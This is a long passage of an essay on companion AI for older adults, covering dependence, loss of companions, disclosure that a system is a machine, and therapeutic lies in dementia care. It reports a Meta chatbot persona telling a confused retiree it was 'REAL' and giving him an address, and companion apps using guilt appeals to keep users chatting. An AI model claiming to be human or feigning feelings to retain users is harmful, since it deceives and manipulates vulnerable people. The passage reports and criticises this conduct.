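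The gap is large enough to call for caution. It is about 0.7 standard deviations, twice the before-and-after improvement that Satake and colleagues found when they pooled mostly uncontrolled studies. Yet 36% of the users in Guangzhou talked to AI for company less than once a week. Such infrequent conversation seems unlikely to have so large an effect, so some of the gap probably reflects who chooses to use these systems.

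The dependence questions also need more work. Chen and colleagues wrote them for this survey and warn against using them for diagnosis. Relying on a conversation to calm down may be a sensible way to cope, and people in distress will tend to agree that they struggle with their emotions, whatever effect the chatbot has had on them.

### Two trials in younger adults

Two randomised trials have looked at dependence more closely, but neither is about older people. The first, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), recruited 183 people aged 18 to 72, with a mean age of 34. For 21 days, half chatted with Replika, a popular companion app, for at least ten minutes a day. The others played word games such as Wordle for the same time.

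Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, a measure of how satisfied people are with their relationships and community. The Replika group reported more desire for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three. That could mean that the chatbot made them want more contact with other people, or that it left them wanting something it could not provide.

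Four weeks after the trial ended, 62% of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey had carried on playing, while 22% of the Replika users had carried on chatting. By that measure the word games were more habit-forming. But continued use is a weak sign of dependence because it also reflects enjoyment, and few people worry about a daily crossword habit. The trial is evidence that three weeks of exposure does not make most people dependent. It is much weaker evidence about bereaved people who go looking for company because, unlike many real users, the participants had not sought out a companion.

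The larger trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The researchers asked 981 adults with a mean age of 40 to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence (distress at separation and a sense of needing the chatbot) and problematic use (compulsive use with harmful consequences).

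People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial lonelier, saw other people less, and scored higher on both dependence and problematic use. Guingrich and Graziano describe these associations as small. Participants chose how long to talk, so the random assignment cannot show whether longer use caused these outcomes. Lonelier people may have talked for longer. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper, the team's preregistered research questions concerned voice and topic.

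The range of daily use was also narrow. The average was about five minutes, and the heaviest user averaged 28. We therefore cannot infer from these figures what happens to someone who has a talking robot within reach all day.

The trial's randomised comparisons are more reassuring. After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, both voice groups were slightly less dependent than the text group, and people assigned personal topics were slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics. These advantages faded with longer daily use. The voices also led people to talk for longer, so adjusting for time partly undoes the randomisation. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT made anyone more or less lonely.

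### When the companion goes away

Researchers can learn more about attachment by taking the companion away. In the Japanese absence study, 13 people with a mean age of 83, many with some cognitive decline, lived with a small talking robot called RoBoHoN for one to four months. All but one lived in their own homes. The researchers questioned the participants when taking the robot away and again two months later.

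After the robot was removed, participants' self-rated loneliness rose from 1.8 to 2.8 on a five-point scale. One participant reported no loneliness, and nine adjusted within a week, often because housework, day care or a health problem occupied them. Three took a month or more to adjust. One of them still thought of the robot about seven times a day, and a neighbour lent her a talking thermometer as a substitute. None of the participants regretted having had the robot.

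The hardest case was a nursing-home resident who was still lonely after two months. She had screamed before the robot came, and her caregiver said she did so more often after it left, especially at night. The caregiver opposed bringing the robot back, fearing that a second loss would be worse.

The average may overstate or understate the effect of losing the robot. The researchers did not measure loneliness before the robot arrived, so some of the increase may be a return to how people felt beforehand. The study also excluded three other participants who bought the same model when their robot was due to be taken away, and they may have been among the most attached.

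Many older people do not form a strong attachment. In *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots* (Lee, Yun and Park, 2024), 41 people received Hyodol dolls. Six returned them within a week and another 11 after four months, although they could have kept them for free. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, older people without known cognitive impairment met a humanoid robot repeatedly over four weeks. Their attachment did not change significantly, but two participants became highly attached and stayed so. Reactions also varied among the care-home residents with dementia in *Living with a robot at home* (Hung, Case and colleagues, 2026). When a robot left, one resident said "I have a friend and he left", while others were indifferent.

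A companion can also change while its user still has it. De Freitas reports that Replika users expressed sadness and longing after the company removed the erotic roleplay feature. In a survey, users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a beloved pet. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) relates such cases to "ambiguous loss", in which something loved is neither fully present nor fully gone. None of this evidence is specific to older people, but ElliQ's users face the same risk because its software changes every few weeks.

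Users can also lose a companion AI when its maker goes out of business. Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye* reports that when the maker of Moxie, a talking robot for children, was about to close, it warned customers that the service would probably end within days. Older adults who borrow robots from an ageing agency face the same risk, and could also lose them if the agency's funding ends.

Researchers have some experience of ending studies more gently. After the month-long study of voice assistants in *From Our Lab to Their Homes* (2024), older participants could keep the smart speaker or take its market price in cash. The paper also recommends longer access where possible, affordable alternatives and a closing conversation. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) adds that attached users should be supported and that someone should decide what happens to the data the robot has stored about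 them. Users should make that decision themselves where possible, because deleting the data protects their privacy but may make it impossible to bring back the same companion.

### Do robots replace relatives and staff?

There is little evidence on how robots affect older people's contact with other people, and the findings depend heavily on what the robot does. Hung and colleagues placed 20 telepresence robots, essentially video screens on wheels, in five Canadian care homes. Relatives could start a call and steer the robot to the resident without help from staff. These robots give families another way to visit, but they connect residents with people rather than serve as companions themselves.

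Talking companions may sometimes help older users connect with other people too. One woman in the Japanese study said she enjoyed hearing her friend remark on the robot's responses while they talked on the phone. Another said she had become more open to other people and stayed that way after the robot was gone. These are single reports, and the Tokyo trial found no increase in contact with other people.

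Displacement can also begin with the family. In *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, some only children were willing for a robot to make up for their absence, particularly when a parent lived alone, but others objected. If a son visits less because the robot is there, his mother loses company without choosing to. Some philosophers have the same worry about replacing staff, since an older person can talk to a cleaner and tell them where the furniture should go, and loses both opportunities when a robot does the cleaning.

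A trial with autistic children suggests how to test for displacement. *Engagement Is Not Transfer* (2026) describes how researchers randomly assigned families to keep using a home robot or put it away for eight weeks. *Beyond Usability* (2026) reports that several children approached other people more after the robot was gone, although continued use had reduced anxiety. But in 11 of the 18 families that put the robot away, caregivers did more with the child, such as reading or playing outdoors, and nine families reported more screen time. A widow who lives alone may have nobody to spend more time with her, so withdrawing a companion AI could leave her with only the television.

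### Limits, prompts and breaks

The usual proposals are a daily limit, a prompt to call a friend, or a reminder to take a break. There are decent arguments for them. Some users want to talk to the companion less but find it difficult, and the heavier users in the MIT and OpenAI trial fared worse. Manipulative apps also make the choice to continue less than fully voluntary, so intervening could count as soft paternalism.

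The objection is that a limit on use can deprive a lonely adult of company she has chosen, for her own good and against her will. If she understands what she is doing, this is hard paternalism, which few people would accept for novels or the radio. Applying the limit only to people over a certain age would also be ageist. The evidence for a limit is poor too. No trial has shown that longer use causes the harm, and in Guangzhou frequency of use had no clear link with loneliness. The people there with the weakest social networks showed the largest apparent benefit, and they would have the least to turn to when the robot was unavailable.

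This objection is much weaker against a limit that the user sets herself and can lift. She has consented to it, so it is not paternalism, and it serves people who want to cut down. Chen and colleagues suggest reminders and stopping options under the user's control, but stress that researchers still have to test whether these help.

A prompt to call a friend interferes very little if the user can switch it off. But it is useful only if she has a friend to call, and a daily prompt would be tactless if she has outlived her friends. The assistant would do better to offer to dial a particular person who has said they would like to hear from her, or to mention a lunch club that can collect her. A break reminder also interferes little, but a forced break is a short limit on use.

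The strongest case is for removing guilt appeals, and De Freitas recommends doing so without trying to reduce users' attachment to the companion. Removing them takes away nothing the user asked for, and it lets her leave more easily if she wants to.

Limits on use are riskier for people with memory loss, the group for whom families may most want them. A user who cannot remember why the robot has stopped answering may feel the loss anew each time. Before setting a limit, a caregiver could ask the questions that Chen and colleagues propose for community staff: what the user gets from the conversations, whether they are hard to end, whether she is distressed when the system is unavailable, and whether the routine fits with the human contact she wants. If she is content and still sees the people she wants to see, she is not dependent on the robot and does not need a limit.

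## When does an assistant deceive someone about being a machine?

An older adult can be content with a companion AI, and not dependent on it, while believing something false about it. They may think it is a person or a live animal, or that it misses them when they go out. Deception here means causing or deliberately sustaining a false belief, by words, appearance or silence, although philosophers dispute whether it also requires intent. Disclosure means telling users that they are dealing with a machine.

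### Four routes to a false belief

An assistant deceives someone most directly when it says it is human. In March 2025 a confused 76-year-old man asked a chatbot made by Meta, the company that owns Facebook, whether it was real, and it falsely said that it was.

A machine can also mislead by looking or sounding alive. *Robot Dilemmas*, by Redmalm, Iversen and colleagues, describes a woman in a Swedish nursing home who kept a bowl of water and some cat food in her room for her robot cat. Staff had switched the robot off for good, and she praised it for being so calm. Fur and the shape of a cat are enough to mislead such a user, even if nobody tells her anything false.

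Voices can have the same effect. *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* reports how older people and carers responded to the idea of giving Pepper, the humanoid robot, a relative's voice. One older participant answered, "That would deceive me, I don't want that". Others thought the robot should keep its own funny way of speaking. *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) notes that Amazon has already demonstrated an Alexa feature that recreates a person's voice from recordings, even if that person is dead.

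Displays of feeling can also mislead, though less obviously. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, older people met the robot Pepper repeatedly over four weeks, and it told them about the Seven Wonders of the World. It raised its chin and spoke faster and at a higher pitch to seem happy, and lowered its head and slowed down to seem sad. A listener who concludes that Pepper is sad has probably formed a false belief, though nobody can prove that a machine feels nothing. Such beliefs can be a burden. For example, some older people may fear that their robot will forget them while they are away, according to *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations*, a review of robotic coaches.

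The remaining way to deceive someone is to stay silent. Suppose a widower gets automated check-in calls and asks the voice whether it got home safely through the snow. If the software moves on to how he is sleeping, it has said nothing false, but he will still think a person is calling him. Often the people around the machine are the ones who keep quiet. One resident in the Swedish study never let go of her robot dog. Staff never told her an outright lie, but they swapped the dog for an identical one when it got dirty and replaced it twice more when it broke.

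Failing to tell users that a human is involved can also mislead them. A user who thinks that only software is listening may tell it things she would never tell a stranger. In the Tokyo trial of BOCCO emo, by contrast, participants knew that operators wrote the robot's replies.

A developer can instruct a chatbot not to claim it is human and train it to correct users who seem to think it is. The impression a robot cat gives is harder to control, because it depends partly on the user's state of mind.

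### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue, a retired chef in New Jersey, had a stroke on his 68th birthday in 2017. He recovered physically but could no longer concentrate well enough to cook, even at home, and Facebook became his main social outlet outside the family. By early 2025 he had spells of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away. In *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz (2025) used the family's account and the chat transcript, which is only about a thousand words long, to reconstruct what happened next.

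Wongbandue's first message to "Big sis Billie", a persona Meta had created, was the single letter T, apparently typed by accident. The chatbot answered and soon began to flirt. At first he addressed it as a sister. In garbled messages he told it that he had had a stroke and was confused, and when it said it had romantic feelings for him, he suggested waiting until they had met. It offered to visit him, but he suggested visiting it instead. Then he asked several times whether it was real. "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" it replied, and when he asked where it lived, it gave him a New York address and a door code.

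On 25 March his family tried to keep him at home. Linda hid his phone, and their son called the police, who told her they could not stop him leaving but persuaded him to carry a tracking tag. At 8.45 that evening he hurried towards the station with a roller bag. He fell near a university car park, injured his head and neck, and died on 28 March after three days on life support.

The chat did carry labels. Text at the top read "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate," and "AI" appeared in smaller type beneath the persona's name. But the chatbot's first few messages pushed the warning off the screen, and the profile picture had a blue tick beside it, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic. The "AI" label also helps only readers who know what the letters mean. After Wongbandue's fall, his daughter Julie looked at the messages. Her mother Linda, a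 retired nurse, answered "It's a what?" when Julie told her that Billie was an AI.

The chatbot's own answer mattered more than any of this. Wongbandue had doubts and raised them with the chatbot, which could have settled them but instead claimed to be real. A direct reply will usually outweigh small print for a user of any age. His confusion made him easier to mislead and probably made the journey more dangerous, but the reply would have been just as false if he had been 40 and healthy. Julie thinks he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. That is plausible, though nobody can know, and by the day he left even his family could not persuade him to stay.

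Meta declined to comment on the death. Its internal rules for chatbots, which were more than 200 pages long, did not restrict bots from telling users they were real people or from proposing to meet them. After Reuters sent questions, the company removed passages that allowed romantic role play with children but kept those that let bots give false information and engage in romantic role play with adults. Four months after Wongbandue's death, Billie was still flirting with a Reuters reporter and suggesting a date at an actual rooftop bar in Manhattan, and Meta's personas were still assuring users that they were real.

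An Instagram account with the same persona later went offline, according to The Decoder's *Meta's human-like chatbot personas can mislead users and result in real-world harm*. Meta and OpenAI both added rules for their chatbots, but *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that these concerned teenagers, so they would not have helped Wongbandue, who was 76. New York now requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as machines at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. Wongbandue's chat already opened with a notice, and it might have been too short for a second one to appear.

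### Does robot company depend on delusion?

Hardly anyone defends what Big sis Billie wrote. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, made a much broader charge, which covers robots that claim nothing and injure nobody. Robert Sparrow is a philosopher and Linda Sparrow an aged-care consultant. Their argument, read together with Robert Sparrow's earlier paper on robot pets, *The march of the robot dogs*, goes like this:

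1. A robot feels nothing, so it cannot care about the person it keeps company.
2. People benefit much from its company only if they believe, perhaps without noticing, that it does care or that it is a real animal.
3. The benefit therefore depends on a delusion.
4. A delusion of this kind is bad for people, however pleasant it feels.
5. So it is wrong to design robots, or give them to older people, in order to produce that benefit.

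Few people would have disputed that the robots of 2006 felt nothing. Whether delusion is bad for people depends on what wellbeing is. Anyone who equates wellbeing with pleasant experience will disagree with the Sparrows, because on that view a delusion does no harm if the person never discovers it. Their claim is more plausible if wellbeing means getting what one wants, because most people want friends who actually care about them, not just the impression of having them.

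*The march of the robot dogs* adds a moral reason. It argues that people have a duty to themselves to see the world accurately, and that anyone who dotes on a robot pet breaches it through "sentimentality of a morally deplorable sort". The paper calls this duty weak, so an hour's relief from fear could presumably outweigh it. It is also hard to see how a man with severe dementia, who cannot tell the robot from a cat, could be failing in any duty.

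Robert Sparrow later restated the case in terms of respect and recognition, which human carers can give and robots cannot. Most people consider it a moral failing when carers withhold them. This argument applies even if the user isn't deluded, although Sparrow still objects to the delusion. It is a strong objection to a robot that replaces a carer but a much weaker one to a robot that a carer brings along.

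The claim that people benefit only if they are deluded is the easiest to attack, because people can knowingly enjoy a pretence. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares these technologies to stage magic. Audiences enjoy watching a magician saw a woman in half even though they know it is a trick. Coghlan, Waycott and colleagues, in *Dignity, Autonomy, and Style of Company*, cite focus groups in which older people living independently handled several robot pets. The researchers who ran those groups thought that people who "give in to the fiction" could find fulfilment and an emotional connection in it, although a few participants found the robots creepy.

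Dementia does not always rule out this kind of play. In a study of five Swedish dementia homes, some residents thought a robot pet was real and others thought it was fake. Several left the question open and cuddled it much as a child cuddles a doll, according to *Sociology of emotion and affect*. Whether residents thought the pet was real did not necessarily change how they treated it.

But someone at a magic show can stop playing along when the fire alarm rings. *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* (Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues, 2023) describes a nursing-home resident in Ireland who kept getting up to fetch milk for her robot pet, although she could not walk safely on her own. She grew irritated when staff stopped her. She was not pretending, or at least could not stop pretending when it became dangerous.

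The Sparrows' argument therefore fails as a general claim about older people, because most of them have no cognitive impairment and know that the pet they are stroking is a robot. It still applies to people who cannot recognise the pretence. Their comfort may depend on a false belief, and how bad that belief is for them remains in dispute.

### Intent, harm and hidden abilities

Another reply to the Sparrows is that PARO, the robot seal, deceives nobody, because nobody is trying to make people think it is a seal. The philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper take this view, holding that deception requires an intention to create a false belief and that PARO can comfort people who hold no false belief about it. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, disagree. They focus on the person who is deceived and point out that false beliefs can arise,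 in animals as well as people, without anyone intending them. For example, a hoverfly's stripes deter birds that mistake it for a wasp, although the fly does not intend to deceive them.

The Wongbandue case supports the Sharkeys' view that deception does not require intent. It is doubtful whether a chatbot can intend to deceive, and presumably nobody at Meta wanted a man in New Jersey to believe that a woman was waiting for him in Manhattan. The company only let its bots claim to be real. If deception requires someone who intends the particular false belief, one of the clearest cases on record may not count. One could reply that Meta wanted its personas to seem lifelike in general, but that broader test would also cover PARO, whose designers gave it fur for the same reason.

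Sharkey and Sharkey argue that whether a robot's deception is wrong depends on whether it harms individuals or society, for instance because users overestimate what the robot can do or think it is sentient. By that standard, the woman with the switched-off cat was deceived but, as far as anyone could tell, not wronged. Care homes can apply this test because they can watch for harm, though they cannot inspect a designer's motives.

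The test would give an awkward result if Linda had managed to keep her husband at home that evening. He would have suffered little harm, yet many people would still think the chatbot's answer had wronged him. Counting the risk of harm as well as actual harm removes much of this difficulty, but not all of it, since some people object to being fooled even when it is safe.

In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher sorts cases by what the false signal is about. A robot can mislead its user about the outside world, for example by telling a widow that her husband will be home soon. It can also feign a feeling or an ability, or hide an ability. Danaher argues that feigned feelings are best not called deception, but that hiding an ability amounts to betrayal.

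Some people defend robots that feign feelings by pointing out that humans judge one another's feelings by behaviour, because they have no better evidence. On this view, if a robot reliably acts concerned when its user is ill, and its design gives her a fair idea of what it can do, she gets what the display led her to expect. Opponents fear that robots' displays of emotion leave people open to manipulation or gradually damage their ability to respond to social cues from other people. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* sets out both positions.

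The guilt appeals that De Freitas found on companion platforms justify the worry about manipulation. When an app tells a departing user that it exists solely for her, it feigns a feeling to keep her there. A robot that merely sounds pleased at good news does not influence what she does. Danaher's tolerance seems right for the robot but wrong for the app, so whether a display of feeling is acceptable depends partly on what it gets the user to do.

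Hidden abilities can deceive even people who know that an assistant is a machine. Someone who can see that Hyodol, the Korean grandchild doll, is a doll may not know what else it does. In 2021 it was also reporting to owners' children and social workers. An owner who did not know this was mistaken about something far more important to her than whether the doll was fond of her.

Big sis Billie fits Danaher's categories poorly. Danaher might excuse its feigned affection, but it also claimed to have a body and an apartment. However consistently it behaved, it could not have met Wongbandue there.

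### What older people think about it

Sparrow and Sparrow's proposed test for robots in aged care is a process of deliberation that would include older people. Surveys are a poor substitute, but they do record what people say they want.

In June 2020 Berridge and colleagues surveyed volunteers from a panel run by a university in Oregon. They asked the volunteers to imagine having dementia and to say how comfortable they would be with their main supporter "letting you believe that an artificial companion is a real human". They analysed the answers of 825 people aged 25 to 88, 60% of whom were over 64. About 69% were uncomfortable with the idea, and those over 64 were less comfortable with it than younger people.

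| Answer | Under 65 | 65 and over | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very uncomfortable | 35.7% | 48.9% | 43.6% |
| Somewhat uncomfortable | 28.0% | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| Somewhat comfortable | 24.5% | 20.2% | 21.9% |
| Very comfortable | 11.8% | 6.9% | 8.8% |

After adjustment for other characteristics, women were less comfortable than men, and people who felt confident with computers were more comfortable than others. The quarter of the sample who reported memory problems did not answer significantly differently from everyone else, and neither did people whose parents had had dementia. The survey provides no evidence that people with closer experience of the disease are more willing to accept a comforting illusion.

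These were predictions by people who did not have dementia. Several respondents said they could not tell how they would feel, and 16 thought they would no longer have an opinion or care. The panel was also about 95% white and unusually well educated. The question concerned a supposed human, so we can learn little from it about robot cats. Still, the survey is good evidence against assuming that people would agree to the illusion if asked. Three in ten said they would be comfortable with it, which is a reason to ask each person while they can still answer.

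*Designing Ethical Social Robots* directly tested a robot's displays of feeling and found that they made little difference. Fourteen older adults without known cognitive impairment each had eight short sessions with the robot Pepper. Ten of them met an emotional version for half the sessions and a neutral version for the other half, while four met only the neutral one. The ten rated the robot no differently after the emotional sessions than after the neutral ones. But they saw it as more of a social presence than the other four did, and agreed more strongly that they had feelings for it.

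At the end, the researchers asked whether Pepper had been emotionally deceptive. Three people thought so, and all three found this acceptable because the robot would otherwise have seemed too much like a machine. Two of them were the participants who had become highly attached to it. Most of the others saw no deception, saying that Pepper was obviously a machine.

That is mildly reassuring, but the study could easily have missed an effect. Its groups were tiny, and the researchers deliberately kept the emotional displays slight. They also never measured whether anyone believed Pepper had feelings, but inferred deception from ratings of qualities like the robot's intelligence and social presence. Before the final question, they told participants that a robot deceives when it displays emotions, so a "yes" may only mean that someone had noticed the displays.

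In a 2026 study, Yow Wei Quin and colleagues at the Singapore University of Technology and Design invited 140 people aged 60 to 89 to talk to Ami Chat, a chatbot that appears as a cartoon Singaporean woman. People were keener to use such a chatbot when it seemed genuine and when talking to it felt like talking to a friend. Once the researchers accounted for how close the conversation felt, people who saw the chatbot as more human-like were less keen, according to Asia Research News' *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than ‘human’*. The study attracted headlines saying that older people prefer companions that don't pretend to be human.

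Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026) leaves out that adjustment, which is important because the finding is a comparison between people who felt equally close to Ami. A human-like manner may have helped make the chatbot feel close, in which case it could still help on balance. Participants all met the same chatbot once, and it was plainly a cartoon. None of them tried one that claimed to be a person, so the study did not test whether people would reject it. Yow concludes that a sociable chatbot may be welcome as long as it does not pass itself off as human, which is sensible advice but goes somewhat beyond the data.

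But other research supports it. Coghlan and colleagues cite an Israeli study in which independent older adults watched videos of six robots and rejected those that seemed inauthentic or pretended to be friends or pets. They also interviewed 16 Australians who lived alone, some of whom found certain robots patronising. Older people who can see through a pretence may well take it as an insult to their intelligence.

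### What care staff do

Staff in dementia care tend to worry less about deception than philosophers do. Koh and colleagues analysed interviews with 22 care professionals and managers from eight Irish nursing homes. Most favoured going along with residents who thought a robot pet was alive, and several saw its realistic appearance as an advantage. A few had misgivings, and one pointed out that a resident who believes the cat is real may start to worry that she has never seen it eat or drink.

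Only seven of the 22 had used such a robot with residents. Staff are also not neutral, because they stand to gain from the illusion. One said that once residents are comfortable, "your work's easier". Staff may still be right about what comforts people.

Between 2022 and 2024, Redmalm and colleagues conducted 93 interviews at 13 Swedish nursing homes and spent time on the dementia wards of eight. Swedish guidelines are strict about telling residents the truth about robots, but only a few of the staff consistently did so. One nurse would invite a resident to stroke "new technology" that looked like a cat. Even she sometimes called it a beautiful cat, though she would explain what it was once the resident took an interest.

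Most of the others played along, and some added to the pretence. Staff in one home had learned to toss a robot cat gently into a resident's lap so that it seemed to have jumped there. Elsewhere, staff and relatives supplied leashes and food bowls, and made up stories about how an animal had come to live in the home. One care worker called this "plain lies", while others spoke of joining residents in their own reality.

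A nurse had heard from a colleague about a resident who was given a robot cat and treated it as alive. The resident petted it, noticed that its ears felt like plastic, and suggested taking it to a vet. When she looked more closely and realised it was a robot, she asked, "Why are you trying to trick me?" The story is second-hand, but the study of five Swedish homes also found residents who became angry because they felt manipulated into playing with a fake. People with dementia have good days and bad days, so someone who accepts the cat one day may later realise that it is a robot.

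### Why one notice is not enough

Most products show a notice that the assistant is a machine once, during setup. That may be enough for a user with a sound memory, if the notice is clear and the assistant doesn't later contradict it. But a user with memory loss may never see the notice, because a daughter or son often creates the account and is the only person who reads it.

Even if she reads it and understands it, she still has to remember it weeks later, when she is deciding whether to make up the spare bed for the friendly voice on the telephone. People with short-term memory loss may forget an explanation within hours. The Swedish nurse who took the most trouble to tell the truth admitted that staff could have to introduce the same robot cat several times a day. A signed form would still prove that the company had informed her, even after she had forgotten what she was told. *Exploring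 the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* reports that some ethicists consider it especially wrong to let people with dementia take a chatbot for a human. A notice can't prevent that mistake once the user has forgotten it.

Repeating the notice may mildly annoy someone who remembers it, but someone who has forgotten it hears it as news each time. If she loves her robot cat, she may learn every day that it isn't real. One Swedish nurse called it "cruel" to keep exposing the robot's mechanical parts, and compared it to sitting in a cinema beside someone who insists on explaining the special effects. Repetition may not even work, since a resident who puts out food for a motionless robot is unlikely to be persuaded by a reminder that it is a machine.

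It is uncertain how much distress repeated disclosure causes. The evidence comes from staff reports, and none of these studies compared residents who were regularly told the truth with residents who were not. Some residents may not be upset, and staff who expect them to be may stop explaining before they learn how residents react.

Designers can reduce the need to remind users that an assistant is a machine by building in cues that require no memory. ElliQ looks like a lamp, so a user who forgets every explanation can still see that no person is in the room. A recognisably synthetic voice could serve the same purpose on the telephone. Such cues will not work for everyone, as the switched-off cat shows, but they do not distress the user.

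The timing of a disclosure also matters more than its frequency. When a user asks whether she is talking to a person, a truthful answer helps her more than a dozen scheduled notices, because she wants to know at that moment. The resident who remarked on the cat's plastic ears was close to asking, and a kind explanation then might have spared her the feeling that staff had tricked her. A false belief also needs attention when the user is about to act on it at some risk, for example by fetching milk on unsteady legs or packing a bag for New York. If she is only stroking the cat and has asked nothing, an interruption would disturb her and have little obvious benefit.

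A good nurse can make these judgements from a resident's face and the sort of day she is having. A chatbot that sees only typed words has much less to go on, so it is poorly placed to decide that someone would be happier not knowing. It can at least recognise a direct question, such as the one Wongbandue asked more than once.

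## Is it ever right for an assistant to lie to a person with dementia?

Every evening at six, a widow with dementia asks her AI assistant when her husband will be home. He died four years ago. She knows she is talking to a machine, but she believes her husband is alive. The assistant's designers have to choose whether it should correct her, leave the belief alone or reinforce it.

Relatives and care staff faced this choice before AI assistants existed. Many tell people with dementia therapeutic lies, which are falsehoods meant to spare them distress or make care possible.

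### What human carers do

Carers have roughly five ways to answer the widow. They can correct her by telling her that her husband has died. They can validate the feeling behind her question, perhaps by saying that she must miss him, without confirming or denying that he is alive. They can redirect her to something else, such as supper or a photograph. They can go along with her belief and answer as if it were true ("It'll be lovely to have him back"). Or they can lie outright and tell her something new and false, such as that he is working late.

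*Social Robots for People Living with Dementia* (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, 2025) describes how the bioethicist Rebecca Dresser ranks responses to people with dementia, from distraction and redirection as the mildest to outright lies as the most serious. Dresser would allow outright lies only as a last resort, to protect the person from physical or psychological harm. In one case from the paper, a man's wife became upset every time he said goodbye, so he told her he was going shopping.

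The usual advice depends on the stage of dementia. In the early stages, the advice is to remind people of the date, their age and who their relatives are (Cox, Cheong and Ooi, 2023, *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*). Later, such reminders can cause distress, and carers may do better with other approaches, some of them deceptive.

In a survey of 112 care staff published by Ian James and colleagues in 2006, about 96% said they lied to people with dementia. Most of the Brazilian speech and language therapists surveyed for *Therapeutic lying* had also done so. Their reasons included calming a patient, persuading someone to take medicine and stopping people from leaving the building.

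Surveys miss the lies that people tell without noticing. Murray, Thompson and colleagues (2024), in *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies*, recorded lies as staff told them. A researcher worked shifts as a nurse on two hospital wards in north-east England, where the patients had moderate to severe dementia. In 338 hours, the researcher noted 250 lies by 63 staff. The total includes anything short of the whole truth, even "See you later alligator", so it overstates lying in the ordinary sense. But blatant lies were the largest of the six categories, and staff had planned none of them.

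Murray and colleagues concluded that the effect of a lie depended more on why and how someone told it than on its content. One patient kept asking for "me mam" and settled when a healthcare assistant said, in a reassuring voice, that she was at home. Another patient let a brusque nurse put painkillers in her mouth after hearing that her daughter had rung to insist on them, but later spat them out. This conclusion calls for some caution because the same researcher judged both the motive and the result.

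The answer also depends on what counts as a good result. One patient was shouting for bread. A healthcare assistant promised to fetch it from the fridge, walked out of one door and came back through another. Murray and colleagues class the lie as effective because the shouting stopped, but the patient never got any bread.

In *Care That Matters*, a study of dementia care, some staff felt they had to continue a lie because relatives had hidden the truth. One resident, dressed to leave the nursing home, asked where her husband was. He had died several years before, but she was told that he was at the cottage with her son.

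### What people with dementia say about it

Researchers have much less often asked people with dementia what they think about being lied to. Casey, Lynch and colleagues (2020), in *To Lie or Not to Lie*, held focus groups in Ireland with 14 people with memory problems and 18 carers. Everyone rejected lying with the intention to deceive, but they accepted a "good lie" or "white lie" from a carer who knew the person and wanted to ease their distress. These answers are in tension, since a white lie is also intended to deceive. The participants probably meant to rule out lies that serve the person telling them.

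*The use of therapeutic untruths by learning disability nursing students* also notes that people with dementia condone such untruths in some circumstances. But people who can discuss this in a focus group are probably at an earlier stage of dementia than those who are told most of the lies. Wang and colleagues add that the few studies of this kind rely on people looking back, and that others usually make the decision for them. A project described in Dementia Australia's *Exploring the ethics of technology and AI in dementia care* is trying to change this by having people living with dementia help write its guidelines on technology that simulates experiences.

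### The widow's question, answered five ways

If the assistant corrects the widow, she may hear of her husband's death as news and grieve, and she may do so again tomorrow. She may also refuse to believe it and accuse the assistant of lying. If she takes it in, she can choose how to spend the evening knowing the facts, until she forgets them. Some people will take the news calmly, and a carer who has never gently told the widow the truth cannot know whether she is one of them.

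Validation would mean saying that she seems to be missing him and asking what he was like when he came in from work. That often helps if she wants company or a chance to talk about him, and it tells her nothing she could later find to be false. It may fail if she presses the point, and she may still lay two places for supper.

Redirection, such as offering to ring her daughter, can work quickly. If the assistant does this every evening, it becomes a brush-off, and she may notice that she never gets an answer. It is also not perfectly honest, because a reply chosen to keep her from thinking about his death helps to sustain her false belief, though it gives her no new reason to wait for him.

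When a woman with dementia believes that a relative who has died is still alive, an assistant that goes along with her confirms the belief. That is pleasant if she is sure he is alive, but if she half remembers the funeral, it misleads her just as she is starting to recall the truth. She may then keep supper warm for him or refuse to go to bed because she is waiting for him.

The lie that he is working late and will be back by nine may calm her fastest. But if she remembers it at nine, she will worry that he is late, and the assistant will need another lie. If her daughter mentions his death that same evening, she will have to decide whether to distrust her daughter or the assistant. She will also make choices based on the lie, perhaps turning down an invitation or leaving the front door unlocked. Lies can become less effective with repeated use, according to Cox and colleagues, so carers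 have to keep inventing new ones.

Much of this is prediction, because Murray and colleagues observed single exchanges and did not track what happened when the same question got different answers from night to night. A family could learn more by noting for a week or two how she responds to each of the gentler replies. The regular hour is also a clue to why she asks. If she asks at six because the house is dark and quiet, a lamp on a timer and a call from her daughter at 5:45 might prevent the question.

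### Matthias's four conditions

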